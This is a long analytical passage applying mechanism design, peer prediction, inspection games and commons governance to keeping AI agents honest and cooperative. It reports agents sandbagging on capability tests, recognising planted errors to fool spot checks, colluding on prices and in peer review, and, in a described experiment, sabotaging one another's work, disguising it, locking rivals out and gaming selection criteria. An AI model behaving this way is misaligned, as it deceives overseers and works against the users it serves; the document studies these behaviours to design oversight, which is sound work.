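The revelation principle lets a designer limit the search to truthful rules. Suppose that under some complicated scheme each agent's best plan is to bid two-thirds of its true value. The designer can instead ask for the true value and multiply it by two-thirds on the agent's behalf. The outcome is the same, and no agent has a reason to lie. If any rule produces the outcome the designer wants, a truthful rule does too, but the principle doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists.

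An AI agent usually reports something and then acts, so Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, require both honesty and obedience. An agent might claim that it cannot read scanned tables and then use the lower expectations to skip them. Their version of the principle relies on the fact that a capable agent can pretend to be weak in a test, but a weak agent cannot pass a test beyond its ability. In their model, if more capable agents are also better aligned, the designer can tie permissions to test results and do as well as if it knew each agent's type. If more capable agents are worse aligned, the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions, whatever its test results.

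### Sharing out what a team produces

Suppose each of the ten battery agents can make one careful check, which costs it 1 and adds 5 to the value of the report. With all ten checks the report is worth 50. The team shares out exactly what the report is worth, and nobody can see who checked.

If one agent skips its check, the value falls by 5, to 45. To deter skipping, each agent must expect to lose at least 1 if it skips. Because the shares cannot depend on who skipped, all ten agents must lose at least 1 whenever anyone skips, for a total of at least 10. There is only 5 less to share, so no way of dividing the value deters all ten agents from skipping.

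The economist Bengt Holmström proved the general result in 1982. If s_i(x) is what member i receives when the team produces x, a member has full incentive to work only if it receives the whole of any extra value it creates, so that s_i′(x) = 1. Sharing out exactly what the team produces means that

s_1′(x) + … + s_n′(x) = 1,

and with two or more members the slopes cannot all equal one.

Holmström's remedy is to add an outside party, so that the agents' payments no longer have to add up to the value of the report. The outsider promises each agent 5 if the report is worth 50 and nothing otherwise. An agent that skips its check now saves 1 but loses 5. If all ten agents check, the outsider pays them the full 50.

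Under this scheme, one honest mistake loses everyone their pay, and an agent that expects another to skip its check has no reason to do its own. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that the outsider also profits from failure and could pay one member to cause it.

For AI agents, the equation matters only if the reward is scarce. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited, because a designer can raise a number in a training program without paying anyone. An operator that can see individual checks could credit each agent with the full 5. Holmström's problem applies again if the reward is computing time from a fixed budget.

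### When the truth comes out later

A battery agent might forecast that next year's laboratory test will show a loss above 4 per cent, and the team will eventually learn whether it was right. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring such forecasts with the penalty (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

An agent that believes 70 per cent and reports it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims certainty, it expects 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. In general, an agent that believes q and reports p expects

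q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the agent is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Some natural rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between p and y, the average penalty is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so agents learn to overclaim.

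A proper scoring rule can also reward effort. Suppose opening a source would make the agent 98 per cent sure one way or the other, reducing its expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.02. If opening the source costs the agent 1, the team has to multiply the penalty by a little more than 5 to make opening it worthwhile.

### When nobody will learn the answer

Many claims can't be checked against a later test, either because there won't be one or because it will come after publication. Paying two checkers when they agree avoids the need for a test, but it rewards them more for always answering "fine" than for checking honestly. Two checkers who always answer "fine" agree every time without doing the work, while two honest checkers who are each independently right 90 per cent of the time agree only 82 per cent of the time (81 per cent when both are right, plus 1 per cent when both are wrong).

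Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005, called peer prediction. It treats each checker's report as a forecast of the other's. The designer uses the first checker's report to calculate the probability of each possible answer from the second, then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast.

The numbers in an example from Bergemann and colleagues' paper fit a case in which two checkers each read half of a long source. Half of all sources support the claim, so neither checker finds anything wrong. Each of the other sources contains one contradicting passage, which only one checker sees. A checker that finds nothing should therefore think it two-thirds likely that the other found nothing too. A checker that finds the passage knows that the other found nothing. The scores, which are related to the Brier score but with higher being better, are as follows.

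| Report | The other reports "fine" | The other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other checker is honest, the checker that found the passage earns 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it, while one that found nothing expects 5/9 from reporting nothing and 1/3 from inventing a fault. Paying for agreement would have given the checker that found the passage a reason to hide it.

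Checkers can still earn more by colluding. If both always answer "fine", each earns 7/9, while honest checkers average 2/3. Selfish checkers would have trouble keeping this agreement, because either could earn 1 by answering "fault" instead. Two copies of one model might keep it anyway, since they tend to make the same choice at the same time.

The designer also has to know what each checker's finding implies about the other's. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed most of that requirement by using many items at once. Their rule pays for agreement on the same item and deducts for agreement on different items, where only habit could make two answers match. Suppose one figure in ten is wrong. Honest checkers agree on 82 per cent of shared items and about 70 per cent of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.12 per item. Checkers that always answer "fine" always agree on both and earn nothing.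 In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers by rewarding any pair of answers that occurs together more often than it would by chance.

These payments shrink when errors are rare. If one figure in fifty is wrong, as assumed earlier for the battery notes, honest checkers earn a score of only about 0.025 per item. The team would have to pay about 40 times the cost of a check for each unit of score.

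In 2016, Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised the more basic objection that checkers can coordinate on something that is easy to observe but has little to do with the truth. The battery reviewer did almost exactly this when it only compared files. Suppose two reviewers both do that, and the files disagree on one item in ten. Their reports always match on shared items and match 82 per cent of the time on unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.18 per item. Honest readers earn only 0.12 and do more work.

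### Spot checks and planted errors

Gao and colleagues argue for comparing some of the checkers' reports with those of a trusted evaluator. The evaluator examines a few items, and the rule pays checkers for those items according to whether they match the evaluator. For all other items, it pays them regardless of what they report. They showed that this scheme gives stronger guarantees of honesty than a large class of peer-prediction rules and uses the trusted evaluator less.

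The team still has to choose carefully what the scheme pays for. If one figure in fifty is wrong, a checker that answers "fine" without looking is right 98 per cent of the time, while the honest checkers in the example are right 90 per cent of the time. A bonus for finding errors avoids rewarding the careless checker over the honest ones, but a random spot check will rarely land on an error. The team can solve this by planting errors, so that it knows where some of them are. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

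Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer 1, the team has altered 5 per cent of the figures, and a diligent reviewer finds 90 per cent of the altered ones. With a bonus B for each planted error found, one careful check earns 0.05 × 0.9 × B on average. That exceeds the cost only if

B > 1/(0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 22.

In a report with 200 figures, ten would be planted. A diligent reviewer would find about nine and earn roughly 200, which would just cover its 200 checks. If only 1 per cent were planted, the bonus would have to exceed 111, though the team would pay it less often. The reviewer could also collect every bonus by flagging all 200 figures, so a flag should count only if it comes with the correct number from the source.

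This works only if the reviewer cannot recognise the planted items. If it can, it opens only their ten sources, collects the same 200 and leaves the other 190 figures unread. The team would then be worse off than with no test, because it would see a detection rate of 90 per cent and trust the reviewer.

Reviewers may easily recognise planted errors. If the team changes a figure only in the draft, a reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the draft with the notes, without opening anything else. The false figure has to appear in the notes, the code and the draft, as it would in real contamination. The team would therefore have to plant it in a sealed copy that no other agent reads, and remove it before publication. The planted errors should also resemble the team's real ones, such as 1.4 for 4.1, rather than absurd values that any model would notice.

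People already combine random checks with pay in similar ways, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) proposes that researchers earn credits for good reviews and spend them on submitting papers. An AI verifier would check the reviews, and people would recheck a random tenth of its verdicts. Farooq and Iqbal have not yet tried the scheme.

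### What counts as payment for a model

Gujarat's auditors earned fees they could spend, while a language model's payment might be a promise in its instructions, a budget it controls, or a reward that changes the model during training. The calculations above apply to any of these, but only if the payment affects what the model does.

Promising models money seems to do very little. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a grid. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. Four of the tasks left little room for improvement because the models already got at least 90 per cent right on average, but on the hardest task they got only a quarter right.

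A model may have no use for money, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes that they preferred by their own account. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, on the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. When blind judges had a preference, they chose the version written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time.

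Consequences did have some effect on the models. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of its comparisons with work for no stated cause. The judges were also language models and may have missed small differences. Still, telling the battery reviewer to be thorough seems likely to work better than promising it a reward.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides partly contrary evidence. Motivational prompts raised models' reported motivation, which correlated strongly with effort and performance. But models may report more motivation for tasks they do well, so the correlation does not show that motivation caused the performance.

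Payoffs affect agents' honesty more when they are part of the task than when they are only a reminder in the prompt. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each claimed to value them. If both true values are 10, honest agents get 50 each, but an agent that claims 90 against an honest partner gets 90. In some runs, the rules subtracted 80 or 250 points for a false claim, more than the 40 gained by this lie. Across six models, the size of the penalty changed the rate of lying about twice as much as instructions about honesty did. In another game, where the incentive amounted to a reminder in the prompt, instructions had three times the effect of the incentive. The one model not trained to reason at length, from Meta's Llama family, barely reacted to the penalty in the token game.

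These penalties, like Belotti and colleagues' promises, were only text and numbers, so the difference in results is probably not because one payment was more real. It may be because a penalty in the bargaining game changes which move wins, while a promise of money for adding three numbers doesn't change the right answer. This would also explain why the bonus for sharing worked on o3 agents, which had instructions to maximise revenue. If so, the battery team could write the score into the reviewer's objective, as in "your result is the number of wrong figures you find, less the number you wrongly flag".

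A token budget might work the same way, because an agent that needs tokens to finish its chapter has a use for more of them, regardless of what it wants. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes the related point that how a mechanism will treat an agent later gives the agent an incentive now. None of these experiments let agents earn and spend such a budget.

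### Rewards in training

Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the model would have chosen the reward, so incentive compatibility becomes a claim about which behaviour training produces.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as such a reward. Several models answer a question. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's, and the second model earns

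log P(answer | other answer) − log P(answer).

If reading the other answer raises the estimate from 25 to 50 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers the estimate from 25 to 12.5 per cent, the score is −0.69. The expert only needs to know whether one answer makes the other more likely, not which answer is right.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100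 times.

The result depends on who the peers are. In the training experiment, three of the four models that supplied answers were honest, so a deceptive answer usually differed from the others. The theorems cover a single agent that deviates while the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Shared mistakes could cause similar problems without collusion, because when models give the same wrong answer, one model's answer is easy to predict from another's. All the models are either small or from 2024.

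A model that sets another's reward also passes on its own bias. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a weak checker knows how biased a stronger agent is. The checker either designs the agent's reward or can only approve or reject its work. If it designs the reward, it steers the agent to the answer it prefers itself. Suppose the checker's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is either 0.3 or zero. If the checker designs the reward, the squared error is always 0.01. If it can only approve or reject, it approves the work of both types of agent, so the squared error is 0.09 for the biased agent and zero for the unbiased one. Letting the checker design the reward is therefore better on average only if the chance that the agent is biased exceeds one in nine.

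### Agents that value the group's result

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, draw on the economics of incomplete contracts to argue that no payment scheme is enough on its own. If a rule can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions, it must treat them alike and will be wrong in at least one. The battery team's rule, for example, can distinguish an opened page from an unopened one, but not a careful reading from a glance.

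Their remedy is a prosocial agent, which maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of the group. In the example of the ten checks, suppose the agents share the report's value equally. If a check costs 1 and adds 5 to that value, the checking agent's payoff is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the group's is 5 − 1 = 4. A prosocial agent makes the check when −0.5 + 4λ is positive, so a λ just above 0.125 is enough, and nobody has to observe the check.

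Huang and colleagues tested this with five models in a modified prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose whether to cooperate and, separately, how much effort to make. Contracts could depend on cooperation but not on effort, which was hidden. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no such instruction. The table shows average joint welfare scores, where 100 is the best possible.

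| Contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by software | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents mostly cooperated but made little effort. When the game had no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract shrank from about 60 points to 16, which could be chance.

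The middle column, where agents had no instruction, is perhaps the most useful for a designer, because few operators would tell their agents to be selfish. These agents did badly without a contract and well with one, and enforcing it brought no further improvement. They may have learned what the game was about by negotiating an agreement. The right-hand column is less surprising than it looks, because telling a model to maximise the group's payoff nearly tells it which move to make. Those results show that the models follow the instruction, but not that they would keep following it under pressure.

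The theorem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is also weaker than the title suggests. It assumes that in some situations no rules can make the best joint outcome an equilibrium for self-interested agents, and a loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if rules can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The abstract of the conference version refers to "no common mechanism" where the preprint has "no realistic mechanism". Bergemann and colleagues prove nearly the opposite, that peer scoring can bring about any outcome the agents are able to produce. But they assume unlimited rewards, a designer that knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and a rule that can respond to every action. The two results are consistent, and the battery team is closer to the situation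 in Huang and colleagues' theorem because it cannot see how carefully an agent reads.

Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial agents to collapse while doing better than the others itself. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before working together. That would be hard when the disposition is in a model's weights rather than in a readable prompt.

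### Paying the people who choose the agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when providers and users choose to adopt them. A firm may prefer a selfish agent for bargaining with other firms' agents.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game between principals. In their example, two firms' agents negotiate a contract. Each firm picks a strong or a cheap model, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. Each firm does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second gains by adding the tool, so both end up with a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, their payoffs would have been 3.91 and 4.23.

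If the platform bans the tool, the firms still choose cheap models but get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm gets slightly less than it would without the ban and might well object.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then used recorded results from bargaining between 13 real models. Without intervention, the two principals would settle on a pair of models with a joint payoff of 0.073. Limiting both principals to Google's Gemini models raised this by 11 per cent, but only after the researchers also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model allowed, the outcome could have been worse than with no limit. Under a better scheme, the principals received vouchers if both used a recommended pair of models. This raised the joint payoff by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost about 10 per cent of the original payoff.

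The calculation assumes that principals would respond rationally to the payoffs, but it involved no actual principals, and the models are old. Firms do respond to prices, though, so it is safer to assume that payment would change their behaviour than that a promise of payment in a prompt would change a model's. A platform could in principle offer the same vouchers for deploying prosocial agents, but it would first need a way to distinguish them from selfish agents that behave well only during testing.

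## Penalties, reputation and agreements among agents

A bonus uses some of the battery team's resources each time an agent earns it, while a penalty uses almost none as long as agents obey. But a penalty deters a breach only if somebody is likely enough to notice it and whoever decides to break the rule bears the loss.

### How often to inspect

Suppose the reviewer saves effort worth g by marking a figure "confirmed" without opening its source. An inspector later rechecks a share p of the figures. If it catches the reviewer, the reviewer has to do the check after all, which wipes out the gain, and also pays a fine F. Cheating then brings (1 − p)g − pF on average and honesty brings nothing, so cheating stops paying when

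p ≥ g/(g + F).

With a gain of 1 and a fine of 9, the inspector must recheck at least 10 per cent of the figures, or 20 out of 200. If the reviewer kept its gain after being caught, the minimum share would rise to g/F, or about 11 per cent, because only the fine would offset the gain. An inspector that misses half of the cheating in the figures it rechecks must recheck twice as many.

By this formula, a fine of 99 would cut the rechecks from 20 to two. The economist Gary Becker noticed in 1968 that such reasoning favours rare inspections and enormous fines. However, an agent can't lose more than it has. If the reviewer's whole budget is 4, the inspector must recheck 20 per cent of the figures, however large the official fine is. A huge fine would also ruin an honest reviewer that misread a table.

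The political scientist George Tsebelis added in 1989 that a larger fine may not reduce cheating if the inspector also follows its own interest. Suppose a recheck lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a cheat raises it by 20. The inspector will recheck only if it expects more than 5 per cent of the figures to be unread. If the reviewer cheats less than that, the inspector stops checking and the reviewer starts cheating again, so cheating settles at 5 per cent. The fine doesn't affect this threshold, so raising it only makes the inspector check less often. Software that draws figures for checking at a fixed rate avoids the problem because it doesn't decide whether a check is worthwhile.

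### When agents meet again

Agents can also deter one another without an inspector if they meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose two battery agents check each other's chapters every week. If both are careful, each gets 3, and if both skimp, each gets 1. An agent that skimps while the other is careful gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single week each does better by skimping.

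Now let each agent be careful until the other skimps, and skimp for ever after that. If next week counts δ times as much as this week, staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ). Skimping is worth 5 now and 1 in every later week, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The weight δ can be the probability that there will be another week. The agents must not know which week is the last. If they did, both would skimp in it, so they would have nothing to lose by skimping the week before, and so on back to the first. Even with a high δ, both agents could settle into skimping from the start, since neither gains by being careful alone.

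This threat punishes honest mistakes harshly. If each agent slips about once in a hundred weeks, cooperation lasts only about fifty weeks on average. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, so it forgives a partner that returns to cooperating. It did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. It is unclear whether language models behave more like tit-for-tat or like an agent that never forgives. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) cites games in which language models often defected for good after one betrayal, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found earlier models more forgiving than people.

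### How people look after shared resources

Many real groups share a resource that each member can overuse, such as a pasture or an irrigation canal. Elinor Ostrom, whose grammar of institutions supplied the "or else", studied groups that had sustained such resources for generations, sometimes centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have.

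- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
- The rules on use and upkeep fit local conditions.
- Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
- Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users make their own rules.
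- In large systems, small groups run their part within larger ones.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each household to graze on the summer pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders had a reason to look for violations because he kept half of each fine.

Small first penalties seem to conflict with the inspection formula, under which a smaller fine requires more frequent inspection. Ostrom argued that people mostly comply if they believe others do, and that a small fine reminds the offender and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching. A small fine also does little harm to a person or an AI agent that made a mistake, but it may not reassure other AI agents as it does people.

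Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Elinor Ostrom's design principles for managing shared resources well supported. Most of the evidence comes from communities whose members expected to stay and whose children would use the same resources.

### Punishment that hits the wrong people

In the public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each, a lone free-rider ends with 44 tokens instead of 32. Suppose the others can pay one token to take three from a player. Cancelling the free-rider's gain of 12 costs them four tokens, and each would rather somebody else spent them. Selfish players in a group of strangers would therefore never punish.

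In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) found that people punished free-riders heavily even when they gained nothing by it, and punished more the further a free-rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose close to the maximum when groups stayed together and could punish, but fell over time without punishment.

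Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that punishment can discourage cooperation as well as encourage it. In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only free-riders. In Muscat and Athens, they also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of players' tokens across the cities. Revenge seems to explain part of the punishment of contributors, because players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next.

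Penalties deter free-riding only to the extent that free-riders expect to lose more than contributors do. If free-riding gains an agent 12 tokens, and the group takes 12 from a free-rider but also 6 from a full contributor, the free-rider still comes out 6 tokens ahead. Herrmann and colleagues found that punished free-riders raised their contributions less in cities where contributors were punished more.

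This is a correlation between cities, so it doesn't establish that punishing contributors causes low cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied the level of cooperation experimentally and found more punishment of cooperators where cooperation was high. It suggests that the pattern is reversed between cities because such punishment may drive cooperation down. In the battery team, a drafting agent that lost tokens after a bad review could retaliate by flagging the reviewer's work. Letting only the guard impose penalties would prevent that, though a guard with many false alarms would weaken deterrence in the same way.

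### One greedy agent

In a simple example, four agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes, so each agent can take 12.5 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one agent takes 40 tonnes while the others keep to their share, 22.5 tonnes remain and grow to 45. The same catches the next month would total 77.5 tonnes, so the agents empty the lake. Even if the agent that overfished gets 40 of the last 45 tonnes, it catches 80 tonnes in total, less than the 87.5 it would have caught in seven months by keeping to its share.

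*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a test of this kind for language models, in which even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points out that such failures do not show how far the agents fell short of what was feasible, and calculates a plan that would sustain the resource for comparison.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the 2024 test with four agents over 12 rounds, with and without an uncooperative agent. Software generated that agent's strategy, such as greed hidden behind polite language, false promises, threats or panic buying, and revised it after every round. When all four agents cooperated, groups based on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini always kept the resource going. With one uncooperative agent, GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted 5.2 rounds on average and never completed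 all 12.

According to the abstract, any uncooperative behaviour can bring the system down within one to seven rounds. This can happen, but GPT-5-mini groups still survived all 12 rounds in a fifth of the runs. The contrast with perfect cooperation also holds only for the two GPT models. Even fully cooperative groups of Llama 3.3 70B survived in only 20 per cent of runs, and those of Mistral 7B in none.

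Agents emptied the resource fastest through open greed and more slowly through lying. An agent that punished others for overuse did the least damage, because it acted only when another agent broke the limit. In the version published in 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defences built on language models caught some of these strategies but largely missed others. A hard limit on each agent's catch would have stopped the overfishing without the need to detect lies.

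### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* compares four ways to get agents to cooperate when each is told to maximise its own points. It uses four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

With repetition, the same agents have an 80 per cent chance of playing again after each round. With reputation, agents change partners every round but see the new partner's past moves. With mediation, an agent can hand its decision to a program whose rule everyone knows, such as "cooperate if both of us delegate, otherwise defect". If its partner delegates, an agent gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and 1 by playing for itself.

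In a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on their moves. If an agent that defects while its partner cooperates must pay the partner 2, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every combination. In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. For the right-hand column, they calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

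| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own moves only | 32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. This extends the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

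The paper proves that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all make cooperation an equilibrium. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the agents behaved under the rules. Under reputation, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good reputation. The results were worse when agents saw more history. Most agents have less to do under contracts and mediation, because the group needs only one good proposal, and the agents usually chose it when they voted.

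These results probably overstate how well contracts work, because in the experiment the payments always went through and nobody disputed who had done what. The battery team could make token transfers automatic, but it would still have to verify that a check was done carefully. The near-perfect scores on the right were calculated from games that Tewolde and colleagues ran three times per combination, not from a real market. Still, they suggest that competition between models need not erode cooperation once the rules make cooperation profitable.

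### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* tested its governance graph on collusion, where agents cooperate at their customers' expense. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as its output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each nearly monopolised one product.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran this market 90 times with no rules, 90 with a written prohibition in the agents' prompts, and 90 with the public graph. Under the graph, a program searched the public market data for signs of collusion, such as high concentration. After a warning, firms lost 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit in fines. Firms that returned to competing could recover their standing.

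Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with the graph. The graph helped in all six combinations of models. The ban had little effect overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place.

A fine of 35 per cent often satisfies the deterrence condition. If a firm earns 800 by competing and 1,000 by colluding, it gains 200 from collusion and risks a fine of 350. But if the program detects collusion only half of the time, the expected fine is 175, and collusion remains profitable until the fine rate rises to 75 per cent. The firms seem to have learned partly from being fined, because the program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included a sanction.

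The main doubt about the result is that the program enforced the same measures the researchers used to score collusion, so agents might have learned to stay below the thresholds for concentration and specialisation while keeping prices high in some other way. Profits did fall by about 16 per cent compared with the runs without rules, which suggests a real change, although the fines account for some of the fall. The paper warns that firms could game fixed thresholds. Agents under the graph also received an update on their standing every round, whereas the written ban never changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

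A detailed written rule stopped every violation in Abdullah X's experiment on the restricted file, where the agent had to avoid one recognisable action. Market division, by contrast, builds up over many rounds of choices that each look like ordinary business, so an agent could go along with it without recognising that the ban forbids it.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices through the public board.

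The repeated-game condition explains why they may not need to talk. Suppose n sellers share the customers equally at a high price. One that undercuts the rest slightly takes nearly all the profit for one round, until the others see the new price and cut theirs to cost. Sharing is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For three sellers this is 0.67 and for eight it is 0.875, so collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers but still possible. The threat works because the public board lets everyone see a price cut quickly. Hiding the board is hardly an option, because customers need to see prices too.

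Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition would also push identical sellers to the same price, the wholesale cost. Anthropic's account doesn't give the margin above cost in the runs without a channel. Other research does support the collusion interpretation. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes work by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge more than competition would allow without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes in harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose. A ban on agreements would not cover such cases, so a regulator would have to look at the prices themselves.

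### A flooded queue and a quarrel

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with 2.4 million requests got about one job for every 20,000 attempts. Each agent had a reason to send more requests, since an extra one had no downside for it and slightly raised its chance of getting the next slot. Once all of them did this, no agent had an advantage and the queue was nearly useless.

A fine for excessive requests would work, but a limit is simpler. If the queue accepts only one open request per agent, asking 30 times a second achieves nothing. In Ostrom's terms, the limit also needs a boundary around the group, because otherwise an agent could start a hundred copies of itself and get a hundred places in the queue. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on good practice, though its success would depend on the agents' motives and prompts.

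Another of Anthropic's experiments set agents against one another by accident. Each of three copies of a model was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, sometimes disguising who had done it.

Over four hours, some groups worked out that the others were also following orders and agreed on a truce. In many of these cases, the agents apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to step in. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce of some kind. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the rest, or did not end at all. Newer models therefore resolve such conflicts better, but not always peacefully, since in some of the Mythos runs that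 ended in a truce, an agent first locked the others out and later let them back in.

A truce between agents can still be a poor result for their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest to choose the language, and in one run an agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losing agents gracefully gave up what their users had asked for, though none of those users had agreed to the contest.

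Penalties would not have addressed the cause, because each agent began by doing exactly what its instructions required. A register of who is already working on which program would have shown the conflict before the first edit, and a named person could have settled it. These two measures correspond to Ostrom's principles of clear boundaries and easy ways to settle disputes.

### Starting again under a new name

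Penalties, reputation and agreements all depend on the agent that broke a rule still being there to face the consequences. A person cannot easily become someone else, but an operator can copy an agent, restart it without its memory or rename it. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose".

Suppose the two battery agents that check each other's chapters give next week's payoffs 0.9 times the weight of this week's, above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation. If each week there is an even chance that an agent returns under a new name that its partner doesn't recognise, the weight on future punishment falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to sustain cooperation even though the agents are as patient as before.

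Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people on the early internet. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate as long as a player's chance of staying for the next round is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before.

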